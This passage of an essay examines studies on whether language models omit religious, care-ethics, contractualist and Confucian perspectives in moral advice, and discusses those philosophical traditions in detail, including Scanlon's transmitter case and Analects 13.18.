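Researchers have counted omissions on a large scale for religion. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the AllFaith benchmark and uses "omissive bias" to mean a model's systematic failure to mention a relevant perspective. (Psychologists use the similar term "omission bias" for people's preference for inaction over action.) Most research on bias looks for something present in the text, such as a slur or a stereotype, and that method can't detect a view that never appears.

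The researchers asked 27 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4, 150 questions about topics such as heartbreak, forgiveness, addiction and honesty. The questions don't mention religion. A typical one is "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?" The system prompt was empty. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored every answer from 0, for no religious reference, to 4, for a mainly religious answer. The researchers converted all scores of 1 or more to 1, so an answer with a single passing reference to God, prayer or an imam counted the same as a mainly religious one.

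The mean score was 0.084. If every answer counts equally, about 340 of the 4,050 answers, or one in twelve, mentioned religion. Most models scored close to 0.1. The clear exception was xAI's Grok 4.20, whose answers mentioned religion more often.

Wingate and colleagues used ordinary people's expectations to judge which omissions matter. They surveyed 1,125 people in the United States, each of whom considered ten questions from a pool of 343. For each question, respondents rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average rating was about 3 ("maybe") and differed little between topics. The more religious respondents were, the more religious content they expected, but those who weren't religious also gave middling ratings.

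Across all 343 questions, the models were only slightly more likely to mention religion where people expected it. The correlation between people's expectations and how much the models mentioned religion was 0.257, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in expectations therefore account for about 7% of the variation in the models' mentions of religion (0.257 squared). The correlation may be weak partly because people gave most questions similar ratings, which left little variation for the models to match.

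### How far to trust the AllFaith figures

The 0.084 depends heavily on how the researchers selected the questions. They began with 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT and extracted about 1.2 million possible questions. One language model cut these to about 4,500, another cut them to about 1,100, and people picked 205. The researchers had instructed both models to keep a question only if a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. They then added 138 questions from religious sources and university colleagues, for a total of 343. Finally, they kept the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' answers.

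That last step makes the 0.084 unusable as an estimate for everyday moral questions. A teacher who built an exam from the questions that last year's class got wrong could not use the results to describe what the class knew. The size of the distortion depends on how often the models mentioned religion in their answers to the 193 questions that the researchers dropped. If that rate had been 30% (an invented figure), the rate for the whole pool would have been about 21%. The correlation is safer, because the researchers calculated it before dropping any questions, but it still describes a pool that models had filtered for religious relevance.

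Each model answered each question once. Wingate and colleagues justify this with informal experiments in which religious content did not vary between runs. Averaging over 27 models also removes some of the noise. But if they selected questions using the same answers they later scored, some questions were included partly because the models happened not to mention religion that time, and a new set of answers would probably score a little higher.

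The survey is also weaker support than it seems. Respondents read that the questions "may come up in conversation between two ordinary people", so their ratings concern human conversation. A person might expect a friend to mention church but not want a chatbot to. Respondents also rated what they would expect, not what a good answer should contain. And a "maybe" is hard to compare with how often religion appears in the answers, since someone who thinks it might come up isn't proved wrong when it comes up in one answer out of twelve. The researchers acknowledge that the two scales measure different things.

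Some of the scoring is questionable. The paper reprints GPT-5.4's advice to a user who regrets many mistakes over the past year as an example of silence on religion, with a score of 0. The answer is mostly practical advice, but it ends by suggesting that a person with serious troubles talk to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The judge was instructed to give a score of 1 to a passing mention of religion, such as one in a list of options, and "spiritual advisor" seems to qualify. The average for all 27 models on this question was 0.04, which is what a single passing mention would produce, so counting GPT-5.4's answer would double it.

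Meditation is another unclear case. In the paper's description of the scoring, meditation counts as a religious practice and earns full marks. But the judge's instructions don't mention it, and the introduction includes a criticism that models suggest meditation instead of prayer. Advice about stress and grief often includes meditation, so this could affect the scores of many answers.

The paper's other example of silence is GPT-5.4's answer to "How old is the universe?", which gave an age of about 13.8 billion years and listed the measurements behind the figure. The researchers count this as an omission because the answer leaves out creation narratives, including young-earth creationism. But the question isn't a moral one and has a verifiable answer, so in Sorensen and colleagues' terms there is no range of reasonable answers to cover. A paragraph on young-earth creationism would have made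 the reply worse. The first model was instructed to discard factual and scientific questions, so this one was either missed by the filter or came from the added questions. Respondents gave it one of the higher expectation scores, 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, so popular expectation is not enough to show that an omission is a fault.

The paper contradicts itself about which topics lead models to mention religion. The abstract and discussion say that models mention it more readily for abstract questions about death or truth than for practical troubles, and that grief is among the lowest-scoring topics. In the results section, grief and happiness score higher than other topics, while worldview and ethics score lower. The topic names differ slightly between the two passages, so they may describe different versions of the question set, but Wingate and colleagues don't explain the difference. Until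 they do, the paper's most interesting claim, that models treat religion as philosophy and not as help with daily life, isn't reliable. Even with an explanation, the evidence on grief would be limited, because the benchmark has only ten questions about it.

The benchmark comes from the Consortium for the Evaluation of Faith and Ethics in AI, a group of "faith-based and research institutions" with members at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. The B. H. Roberts Foundation, where one of the authors works, helped fund the research. Of the 150 questions, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials, 7 from Protestant sources, 5 from Jewish ones and 3 from Catholic ones. The rest came from the ChatGPT conversations, and none came from a Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisation. The researchers disclose all of this. Their religious affiliations are a reason to look closely at their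 choices, though they don't by themselves make the count wrong. Two of those choices, the filtering and the selection for mismatch, made a large gap more likely.

However, their generous scoring raises the measured rate of religious mentions, which is the main reason to take the low result seriously. A single word such as "prayer" was enough for full marks. Even if the judge missed as many mentions as it found, the rate would be only about 17%. The researchers found much the same pattern in models from many companies. So on these questions, current models rarely bring up religion unprompted.

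This is weak evidence about how models survey moral theories. The score treats all religions as one category, so it can't show whether models mention Islamic practice less than Christian practice. The models were also giving advice, not listing theories. A model that offers no religious comfort for heartbreak might still include divine command theory when asked for the main ethical theories.

### The labels models give their own reasoning

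Another way to count is to ask models which theory they are using. Madur did this in the study that showed how much answers vary between runs. The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each answered with and without "thinking mode", a setting in which the model works through a problem before replying. For each scenario, the model gave a verdict, a confidence rating, a framework label and a short explanation. Madur collected 2,963 usable answers.

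At least 75% of the labels were "utilitarian" or "deontological". Gemini had the highest share of utilitarian labels, at about 59%. GPT-5.5 used "deontological" more often than "utilitarian". DeepSeek used the two almost equally, and together they made up 89% of its labels, or 95% in thinking mode. The 75% seems to be for the five models combined, since Madur's figures for GPT-5.5 without thinking mode (30% utilitarian and 41% deontological) add up to only 71%.

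Much of this pattern could come from the study's design, so it doesn't prove that models know only two theories. The models had to choose one of six labels: utilitarian, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualist or other. A model that reasoned from natural law or from Confucian role duties had to call its reasoning "other" or pick the nearest Western label. Madur's results can't show that models avoid religious and non-Western traditions, because he gave the models no way to choose one.

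The order of the labels may also have influenced the models' choices. Madur's description of the method lists "utilitarian" first and "deontological" second, and these were also the two most common choices. If the prompt used the same order, some models may have favoured the labels near the top. All the models received the same prompt, so the order never changed, and we can't tell from the data whether they preferred a theory or its position in the list. Shuffling the labels for each question would easily have solved this.

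The scenarios also favour the two leading theories. Fifteen of the 100 are trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone takes an action that kills one. Philosophers use these cases to separate theories that add up outcomes from theories that forbid certain acts, so the two labels fit them well. The trolley problems can't explain the whole result, because even if every answer to them carried one of the two labels, about 71% of the answers to the other 85 scenarios must have done so too. Those 85 cover fewer than 85 situations, since 50 of them are different wordings or versions of only 20. Many of the scenarios came from Western moral philosophy, all were in English, and no panel of ethicists checked them.

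Madur warns against treating the labels as a reliable guide to how a model reasons, and his data support him. When he compared each model's answers with and without thinking mode, the label changed on 9% to 19% of the scenarios and the verdict on only 1% to 9%, so the models often gave the same verdict under a different label.

He also searched the text of the models' reasoning for typical words, such as "greatest good" for utilitarianism and "categorical imperative" for deontology, and checked whether the theory whose words appeared most often matched the label. It matched at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude, but only 25 of Claude's 286 reasoning texts contained any of the words. Claude tended to write in plainer language, for example about respecting a person's autonomy, and its provider released only short summaries of its reasoning.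 Anyone who counts theories by searching for their names will therefore find fewer in Claude's answers than in Qwen's, even if the two models use the same ideas.

Counts based on different parts of a model's answer can also contradict each other. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* examines models' answers to more than 600 trolley problems. The models leaned towards duties in their reasoning before a verdict, but shifted noticeably towards consequences in the explanations they gave afterwards.

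Labeling its own verdicts is a different task for a model than surveying moral theories. A model might label nine in ten of its verdicts utilitarian and still describe eight theories fairly when a user asks what ethicists think.

### The language of the question

Asking a question in Arabic or Chinese might bring out other traditions. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025, revised 2026), Farid, Lin and colleagues tested 13 freely downloadable models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models judged whether acts were permissible and explained their reasoning. The researchers translated three sets of scenarios from English or Chinese. A fourth set came from earlier work by two of them, with scenarios and human judgments collected separately in each language.

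The analysis of ethical frameworks covered only one of the models, Qwen-3.5-27B, which had the best average performance. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored how strongly each of ten frameworks influenced Qwen's explanations. Utilitarianism came first in five of the six languages, with 38% to 56% of the total weight. In Hindi, deontology came first with 38%, and care ethics was also prominent. Social contract theory received 10% to 14% in every language. Divine command theory never rose above 3%, even in Arabic, whose speakers are mostly Muslim.

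On this evidence, changing the language changes the frameworks a little but doesn't bring in the moral traditions of its speakers. Qwen's verdicts changed more than its reasons did. That finding is about one model, and several features of the study make the percentages uncertain.

The prompts often told the model which framework to use. One of the Hindi prompts, for example, addressed it as an expert in utilitarian ethics, and others asked for a judgment by the standards of deontology or virtue ethics. Utilitarian reasoning in reply to such a prompt shows only that the model followed the instruction. The 38% to 56% figures therefore don't measure the share of utilitarian reasoning that Qwen would produce without such instructions. The differences between languages are less affected, because the same tasks appeared in all six.

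The exception for Hindi is also less secure than it looks. To check the judge, an expert scored 20 of the English explanations and 20 of the Hindi ones. The judge's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi, and 0.14 is large when the leading framework scores 0.38. On the scenarios collected separately in each language, the models also matched speakers' own judgments much less well in Hindi, scoring 0.32 out of 1 compared with 0.75 in English. Some of the difference in frameworks could therefore come from weaker reasoning in Hindi rather than from Indian moral thought.

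Farid and colleagues suggest that the result for Hindi broadly agrees with research that finds a stronger emphasis on duty and community in South Asia. They can't test that idea with their list of frameworks, because it includes no Hindu, Buddhist or Confucian option. The Hindu concept of duty, dharma, depends partly on a person's role and stage of life. If Qwen had reasoned from dharma, the nearest category on the judge's list would have been deontology, which the judge's instructions associate with Kant. Qwen's score in Hindi would therefore have been much the same whether it reasoned like a Kantian or like a Hindu moralist.

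## Checking whether care ethics and contractualism are separate options

A count of omissions gives every missing view the same weight, but some omissions are harmless. For example, a reader loses nothing if a survey describes utilitarianism and leaves out a near-identical theory with another name. Some philosophers would say much the same about leaving out care ethics and contractualism, because they regard care ethics as a form of virtue ethics and contractualism as a form of deontology.

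Someone judging an omission can ask whether the missing view would give a different verdict, whether it would give a different reason for the same verdict, and whether its supporters would say the user's question is about something else. A view that meets none of these conditions is redundant, however famous it is. A missing verdict is the most serious loss because it affects every reader, including those who don't care about the reasons. A different account of the question can change which facts a reader looks for.

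Care ethics and contractualism should be compared with what the survey says about the theories on its list. A scholar can often extend a theory to include a rival's point, but someone who reads ChatGPT's two or three sentences on deontology has only those sentences.

### What care ethicists add

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* traces the theory mainly to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and to Nel Noddings, who both accused older moral theories of male bias. Gilligan's best-known example, in *In a Different Voice* (1982), concerns two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. An interviewer told them about Heinz, whose wife will die without a drug he can't afford, and asked whether he should steal it. Jake said yes, because a life is worth more than money. Amy worried that Heinz might go to prison and leave his wife with nobody to help her if she fell ill again, and she thought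 he should talk to people and find another way to pay. Her answers scored as less mature on the scale psychologists then used to measure moral development. Gilligan argued that while Jake was deciding whether Heinz may break a rule, Amy was answering a different question about how Heinz could keep meeting his wife's needs.

Amy noticed that the wife depends on Heinz and will still depend on him next month. Care ethicists think most moral theories neglect this kind of dependence because they are modelled on independent adults who can bargain, claim their rights or leave. Babies, people with serious illnesses and many old people can't do any of these things.

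Care ethicists also ask for attention to particular people. *Two Concepts of Caring* (Noddings, 1999) distinguishes caring for someone from caring about them. A person can care about starving children abroad, send five dollars and think no more of it. Caring for someone means meeting their needs and noticing how they respond. Noddings came to think she had paid too little attention to caring about strangers, which she now saw as a possible foundation of justice. But she still valued it mainly because it creates conditions in which people can care for one another.

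The care ethicists' criticism of impartial rules is less distinctive than it used to be. Slote (1999), in *Caring versus the Philosophers*, repeats Bernard Williams's example of a husband who can save either his drowning wife or a stranger. If the husband consults a moral principle before choosing his wife, he has, in Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". But Slote also reports that many Kantians have responded to such criticism by asking people to be sensitive to circumstances when they fulfil the duty to promote others' happiness. He adds that utilitarians point out that nobody can maximise happiness without knowing what different people need, and that followers of Ross say weighing duties takes judgment. So if a survey's entry on care ethics only tells readers to consider context and relationships, it adds little to a good description of the usual three theories.

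Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a care home. A utilitarian would compare the effects on everyone's welfare, a deontologist might ask about a promise she once made him, and a virtue ethicist would ask what a loving and sensible daughter would do. A care ethicist might agree with any of their verdicts, but would also want to know how the father responds to the people who look after him now, whether the daughter is exhausted, and why the work fell to her and not to her brothers. The care ethicist would add that the daughter has to work out how she and her father can stay close after the move.

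On some questions a care ethicist may decline to give a verdict. Noddings describes a carer who is tempted to sacrifice a sick man so that several people can live. As the carer reaches for him, his fear and trust hold her back. Noddings refuses to turn this into a principle, and says that a theory which praises or condemns either choice lacks compassion. A survey that asks for each theory's verdict has no obvious way to record her answer.

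Slote thinks care can give a firmer answer without borrowing a rule from deontology. He imagines an uncle who hates his three nephews. If the uncle pays for the eldest to go to medical school, a generous neighbour will spend his own money elsewhere, and the younger two will get nothing. Paying would therefore do the nephews more harm overall, but the uncle refuses because he can't bear to do anything that would make the eldest grateful to him. His hatred stops him from doing the most harm overall, and nobody would say he was following a moral rule. Slote infers that love could likewise lead someone to refuse to kill one loved person, even to save several others. The example does show that a feeling can be directed at one person rather than at the overall outcome, but not that love would always lead to refusal, since a parent might find it just as unbearable to let the other children die.

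### Whether care is a virtue

Slote nevertheless classifies care ethics as a kind of virtue ethics. He argues that if the value of caring came from the relationship, a baby who accepts its mother's care would deserve as much praise as the mother, because the relationship needs them both, and he finds this implausible. He also argues that when a carer does everything she reasonably can, her efforts seem no less admirable if they fail through bad luck or go unnoticed. He concludes that moral value lies in the caring motive, which belongs to a person's character. Sander-Staudt (2006) explains that in this "agent-based" version, the goodness of care is a basic judgment from which other moral judgments follow. Sander-Staudt adds that several other philosophers would also merge the two theories, each in a different way.

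Noddings answered Slote with "a respectful 'no'". She wrote that the baby's response is a real contribution, and so is the smile of a frail old person who can do little else. Carers discover this when such responses stop. Her best example is a school where students complain that nobody cares about them. Their teachers may care deeply and work hard, and so they deserve full credit for their character. But the students and teachers have failed to form caring relations, perhaps through nobody's fault, and Noddings thinks someone has to find out why.

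Virginia Held takes a similar position in *Feminist Ethical Theory* (1999), which contrasts care ethics, with its focus on evaluating relations between people, with theories that are mainly about right action. *The Ethics of Care* (2006) distinguishes care ethics from virtue ethics in the same way, since virtue ethicists concentrate on the character of individuals. Held adds that care is a practice as well as a motive, so a person with kind intentions can still be bad at it. Marshall notes in the introduction to an interview with Held, *the ethics of care*, that she judges care from the recipient's side as well as the provider's. For example, a father who feels humiliated by his daughter's help has a complaint even if her motives are faultless.

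Slote has the better argument about praise, since hardly anyone admires a baby for being fed. But Noddings and Held can concede this and still maintain that the relation is what people should look after, because deciding who deserves admiration is only one part of ethics. Virtue ethicists can reasonably reply that wise teachers would notice their students' unhappiness and look for its cause, and a long account of virtue ethics could include this. ChatGPT's shorter account used the question of what a compassionate and just doctor would do. A reader who applied that question to the school would probably examine the teachers, find them compassionate and stop there. So in surveys of that length, care ethics adds reasons and changes the question, even if Slote is right about how to classify it.

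### Scanlon's formula and the transmitter room

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon calls an act wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or imaginary agreement. He thinks morality rests on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles. In his sense, a person can reasonably reject a principle if they have sufficient reason to, given how living under it would affect them and how the alternatives would affect others.

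His most famous case shows where this view differs from utilitarianism. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment has fallen on his arm and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means cutting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. His injuries won't get worse if the staff wait, but the pain will continue.

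Let J be the harm to Jones of waiting, v the loss to each viewer if the picture goes off, and n the number of viewers. A simple utilitarian would leave Jones there until the match ended if:

n × v > J

If Jones's extra hour of pain is a million times as bad as one viewer's disappointment (an invented figure), a utilitarian would rescue him when 500,000 people are watching but make him wait when five million are. Scanlon would rescue him in both cases. He compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, because no viewer experiences the sum of the disappointments, and Jones's is much larger than any one viewer's.

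Consequentialists can avoid the unattractive verdict. Some hold that no number of small pleasures can outweigh severe pain, and a rule utilitarian might favour a rule of always rescuing people in agony. So the case distinguishes contractualism from the utilitarianism that most surveys describe, but not from every consequentialist theory.

Comparing complaints one at a time makes it hard to justify saving more people rather than fewer. An article on Politika pairs the case of Jones with that of a sailor who can rescue either one person from a sinking island or two people from another. Most people would save the two, but each of the three has the same complaint about being left to drown, so the comparison seems to produce a tie. Scanlon answered in 1998 that the second person in the pair could reasonably reject any principle under which their presence made no difference. Critics reply that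 this person's complaint breaks the tie only in combination with their companion's, so Scanlon is still adding complaints together.

### Whether contractualism belongs under deontology

Scanlon would have the staff rescue Jones even if waiting produced more total pleasure, which fits the usual definition of deontology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also presents contractualism as an interpretation of Kant's idea that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. On this interpretation, respecting people as ends means treating them according to principles they could not reasonably reject. A philosophy lecturer could sensibly teach contractualism in the week on deontology.

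The reasons still differ. Suppose Grey could give White an organ, and that Grey would lose a few years of life while White would gain many more. Most people think Grey would be generous to give it but has no duty to. A deontologist might explain this by saying Grey has a right to his own organs. Scanlon won't use that explanation, because he thinks the right itself needs explaining.

Derek Parfit, who devised the case, argued that Scanlon's theory gives the wrong result, since White's complaint about dying early is stronger than Grey's about losing a few years. Scanlon replies that Parfit looks only at one transplant and overlooks what it would be like to live under the principle, when everyone is a possible donor as well as a possible recipient. If people had to give up an organ whenever somebody else would gain more from it, White might soon have to pass on the organ Grey gave him, and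 nobody could rely on keeping their own. Scanlon thinks this weakens the case for compulsory donation enough that Grey may refuse, though he admits that others may disagree.

Another example is breaking a promise in order to help a stranger. Ross would weigh the duty to keep promises against the duty to do good. Scanlon would ask which exceptions to promise-keeping people could reasonably reject. If people could break a promise whenever doing so would do slightly more good, promises would be worthless, but allowing no exceptions would be unfair to someone in desperate need. Ross and Scanlon might agree on most actual promises, and Scanlon claims only that his account better explains where the exceptions come from.

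ChatGPT's paragraph on deontology in the doctor case contained nothing about justifying the choice to the patient who goes without. Listing contractualism under deontology is harmless if the entry explains that idea, but the word "deontology" alone doesn't convey it.

### Parfit's convergence argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist ethics support the same principles. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. If he was right, a survey that includes one of these theories might seem to cover the other two.

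Parfit began by revising Kant's theory to say that people should follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. Each person has a strong impartial reason to choose the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit argued that nobody's personal reasons would be strong enough to make that choice irrational, and that there are no significantly different principles that everyone could rationally choose. The revised Kantian theory therefore leads to the same principles as a form of rule consequentialism. He then argued that nobody could reasonably reject these principles, because every alternative would give someone a stronger objection.

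Scanlon can resist the last step. Parfit wanted contractualists to let people object to a principle because it makes the world impersonally worse, and to let the burdens on different people add up. In his 2025 paper, Scanlon still admits only personal reasons, and the refusal to add up complaints is what protects Jones. Parfit could protect Jones too, by denying that the outcome with more total pleasure is the best one. But then the consequentialism that converges with the other two theories is no longer the kind that adds everyone's pleasures together.

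Even if Parfit's argument for convergence succeeded completely, it would be a weak reason to leave contractualism off the list. His argument concerns rule consequentialism, while surveys usually describe a theory that judges each act by its results. The theories would also still give different reasons for the same act, since one person may keep a promise because the practice does good and another because breaking it would be unjustifiable to the promisee. And if convergence made contractualism redundant, it would do the same to deontology or consequentialism, so someone who lists both of those can't use Parfit's argument to justify leaving out Scanlon's theory.

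### Why Gauthier's theory is different

"Social contract theory" in a model's list may refer to Scanlon's view or Gauthier's, which differ on who is owed anything. Gauthier's self-interested bargainers give weight to other people's needs only to the extent that they care about them or stand to gain or lose from how those people behave.

Scanlon illustrates the difference with Gerald Gaus's theory, which he groups with Gauthier's. Gaus accepts a moral rule only if every citizen has sufficient reason, by his or her own standards, to prefer it to having no rule on the subject. A single person who thinks the poor deserve nothing could then block a duty to help them. Scanlon asks what has happened to respect for the people whose need gets dismissed. In his own theory, someone deciding whether to reject a principle must consider others' reasons for wanting it.

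Scanlon's and Gauthier's theories differ most over a person who needs lifelong care and can offer nothing in return. Under Scanlon's theory, this person can object to proposed principles like anyone else. Gauthier accepted that people who can't contribute to cooperation fall outside a morality of mutual advantage. Some readers will take this as a refutation of Gauthier, and others as an honest account of where moral duties come from. Because the two theories reach different verdicts here, a survey that includes Scanlon's has not covered Gauthier's.

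### How often the theories disagree

Famous cases can exaggerate a difference, because philosophers invent them to separate theories. *OMIT the Action* gives rough evidence from a wider set of dilemmas. The study had one model, GPT-4.1-mini, play a follower of each of five theories in 657 ambiguous scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, one where the character had to act to bring about an outcome and one where the character had to act to prevent it. The researchers recorded a conflict when two of the five followers consistently preferred opposite outcomes. They found at least one conflict in 218 scenarios, which became the benchmark. The percentages below are out of all 657 scenarios.

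| Pair of theories | Scenarios with opposite verdicts | Share of 657 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism and deontology | 166 | 25% |
| Utilitarianism and contractualism | 84 | 13% |
| Virtue ethics and care ethics | 53 | 8% |
| Deontology and contractualism | 46 | 7% |
| Deontology and virtue ethics | 30 | 5% |
| Virtue ethics and contractualism | 12 | 2% |

Care ethics and virtue ethics conflicted more often than deontology and virtue ethics did, and so did contractualism and deontology. If theories should be listed separately when their verdicts disagree, these figures make it odd to separate deontology from virtue ethics while treating care ethics as part of virtue ethics and contractualism as part of deontology.

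The figures can't settle the philosophical dispute. The prompts told the virtue ethicist not to rely mainly on relationships and the care ethicist not to rely mainly on virtues. This excluded Slote's theory, which combines the two, and probably made the two characters' verdicts differ more. The number for virtue ethics and contractualism could be low because they agree, or because the model changed its preferred outcome between the two versions, which never counted as a conflict. The researchers say the five characters are not authoritative representatives of their traditions.

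### Models that prefer caring outcomes

A model might omit care ethics from its surveys and still favour what a care ethicist would recommend. In *The Morality of Probability* (2025), O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues tested six American and Chinese models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the 18 dilemmas, on subjects such as health, climate and national security. Each dilemma had five possible outcomes, each reflecting a different set of values: utilitarian, deontological, virtue, care or libertarian. The paper defines libertarian values by self-ownership, private property and freedom from interference. The models ranked the outcomes and scored how moral each was from 0 to 100. They did this ten times for each of three lengths of the dilemma.

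The researchers also asked the models to write their own "most moral" outcome for each dilemma and then rate how closely it matched each set of values. The table gives both averages.

| Values | Score for the ready-made outcome | Match with the models' own outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 88.6 | 72.5 |
| Virtue | 87.7 | 60.5 |
| Utilitarian | 85.5 | 77.0 |
| Deontological | 81.5 | 61.8 |
| Libertarian | 61.0 | 39.4 |

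On average, the models rated care and virtue outcomes as the most moral. The paper's abstract reports this for all six models, but Phi-4 gave utilitarian outcomes its highest average score. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 scored care highest on average, but they ranked the utilitarian outcome first more often than the caring one. Care's lead over utilitarianism was only three points. The low score for libertarian outcomes is a much more secure finding than that lead.

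The paper doesn't report that ethicists checked whether each outcome expressed only one set of values. If the caring outcomes had the kindest wording, the models may have favored them for that wording. The experiment included no contractualist outcome, so it can't show how the models would have rated one.

Madur's models, by contrast, called at least three-quarters of their own verdicts utilitarian or deontological. The two studies used different models and dilemmas, which could explain much of the difference. But O'Doherty and colleagues found a smaller difference within their own experiment. The same models scored caring outcomes highest when they judged ready-made outcomes, then described their own outcomes as closest to utilitarianism, with care a few points behind.

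These results are compatible because different theories can support the same outcome for different reasons. A utilitarian can favour spending more on frail old people because they would benefit greatly, and a Kantian can favour it out of respect for their dignity. A model may also use "utilitarian" loosely for any answer that tries to help people. Slote would not expect a caring adviser to mention care ethics. In his account, good people think about the person who needs help, not about whether they are acting caringly, and the theory is for someone else to use in judging them.

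Someone who asks for a survey of moral theories wants those theories and their reasons. If a model recommends that the woman keep her father at home and visit him every day, the advice is caring, but she won't learn from it that some philosophers would question why the work fell to her, or what to search for if she wants to read them.

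## Checking whether Confucian and religious ethics are separate options

People give two opposite reasons for leaving Confucian and religious ethics off a list of moral theories. The first is that a theory already on the list covers them. This reason fails if the tradition supplies a different verdict, reason or account of the question, as care ethics and contractualism do. The second, which is mainly an argument about religion, is that they don't belong on the list because they depend on a culture or faith the reader may not share.

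### Humaneness, ritual, filial devotion and roles

Confucius's sayings and conversations survive in the *Analects*. Its central term is *ren*, or humaneness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* explains that the word once referred to aristocratic birth and looks, but in the *Analects* it becomes an excellence anyone can achieve. It sometimes means caring for others, as one virtue alongside wisdom and courage, and elsewhere seems to mean complete goodness.

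*Li*, or ritual propriety, covers funerals and ancestor worship, but also how to greet a neighbour or serve food to a parent. Confucius accepted the new fashion for silk ceremonial caps, which were cheaper than linen, but rejected the new fashion of bowing to the ruler at the top of the steps to the dais instead of at the bottom. The usual explanation is that the cheaper cap is still respectful, while bowing at the top takes the ruler's permission to come up for granted. Scholars disagree about whether ritual only trains and expresses humaneness or is part of what humaneness is. Aristotle also thought people become good through practice, but he gave ritual no comparable role.

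*Xiao*, or filial devotion, includes supporting one's parents, and Confucius adds that the child's facial expression matters as much as the work. It involves more than obedience. *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep* (Huang, 2017) retells a story in which Confucius's student Zengzi let his father beat him unconscious for damaging some plants, then hid his pain. Confucius disapproved because he thought a good son would have run away and kept his father from doing wrong. He told children to object gently when their parents are wrong. Later Confucians disagreed about what to do if that fails. According to one classic text, the child should obey, while Xunzi thought the child should do what is right.

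In Confucian ethics, people's duties depend on their roles. Mencius listed five relationships: those between parent and child, ruler and minister, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, and friends. Confucians think that everyone deserves moral concern but that people owe more to some than to others.

### The father who stole a sheep

In *Analects* 13.18, a governor boasts to Confucius that a man in his district, known as Upright Gong, testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that in his own village, upright fathers cover up for their sons and upright sons for their fathers, and that "uprightness lies in it".

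Chinese philosophers have argued about this reply for more than two decades. Liu Qingping began the recent debate by calling the reply a source of corruption, since a society where every family hides its criminals will have little justice. In *May We Harm Fellow Humans for the Sake of Kinship Love?*, he also objects to Bryan Van Norden's suggestion that the sheep belonged to a very rich landowner, since it could equally have been all that a poor family owned. Guo Qiyong, the best-known defender of Confucius, answers his critics in *More Than For The Sake of Defense* (2009). His side argues that a son's love for his father is natural, that concern for strangers grows out of it, and that a stable society needs stable families.

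Liu's objection has ancient precedents. Mozi, an early critic of the Confucians, argued that exclusive concern for one's own family leads powerful families to ruin weaker ones, and he recommended a more inclusive concern. A survey that let Confucius represent Chinese ethics would leave out one of his main Chinese opponents, whose views are much closer to utilitarianism than his.

Huang offers a more attractive reading. He translates the disputed verb as "not disclose", which is weaker than "cover up", and argues that for Confucius an upright person makes crooked people straight. The son should therefore try to reform his father, objecting gently and repeatedly until his father returns the sheep. A father whose son had testified against him would be too resentful to listen, so the son's silence keeps reform possible. Investigating the theft is the authorities' job.

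This makes Confucius easier to defend, but Huang takes the ideas of reforming the father and returning the sheep from outside the passage. He also cites Mencius's discussion of what the sage king Shun would do if his father killed someone. Shun would not stop his minister of justice from making the arrest. But according to the summary in *Episode 13 of "This Is the Way"*, a podcast on Chinese philosophy, he would then give up his throne and flee with his father, which goes well beyond silence. Yang (2024), in *Reframing the Issue in 13.18 of the Analects of Confucius*, finds the readings on both sides of the debate unsatisfactory.

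On any of these readings, Confucius and the governor disagree about what the son should do. But Confucius's verdict isn't unique to Confucians. A utilitarian might advise silence if the sheep was worth little and a trial would ruin the family. Ross recognised duties of gratitude, which could include duties to a parent. Germany, which is not usually considered a Confucian country, lets a defendant's close relatives refuse to testify.

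The reasons differ more clearly. The utilitarian's advice would change if testifying did slightly more good, and for Ross, the son is repaying a benefit. For Confucius, the son keeps quiet because he is the man's son, which on Huang's reading also makes him responsible for his father's character. ChatGPT's deontologist would look for a rule that applies to everyone who knows about the theft. For Huang, the son, the magistrate and a passing stranger have different roles, so "Should someone report this?" has no single answer.

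### Virtue ethics or role ethics

Someone might still leave out Confucian ethics on the grounds that it is a kind of virtue ethics. Van Norden and Philip Ivanhoe classify it that way, but Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont call it role ethics and think it has no Western equivalent. Connolly's *Virtues and Roles in Early Confucian Ethics* compares the two interpretations.

The best argument for the virtue reading is that performing a role isn't enough. Two sons can serve their parents the same meal, one with affection and the other with contempt, and Confucius would call only the first filial. Ivanhoe holds that proper action consists largely of "beliefs, attitudes, feelings, and dispositions", not social roles. Confucius also claims that a gentleman who went to live among barbarian tribes would transform them, which suggests that his character doesn't depend on his neighbours. Slingerland (2001),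 in *Virtue Ethics, the Analects, and the Problem of Commensurability*, adds that Aristotle and Confucius describe the process of becoming good in structurally similar ways, although they disagree about its content.

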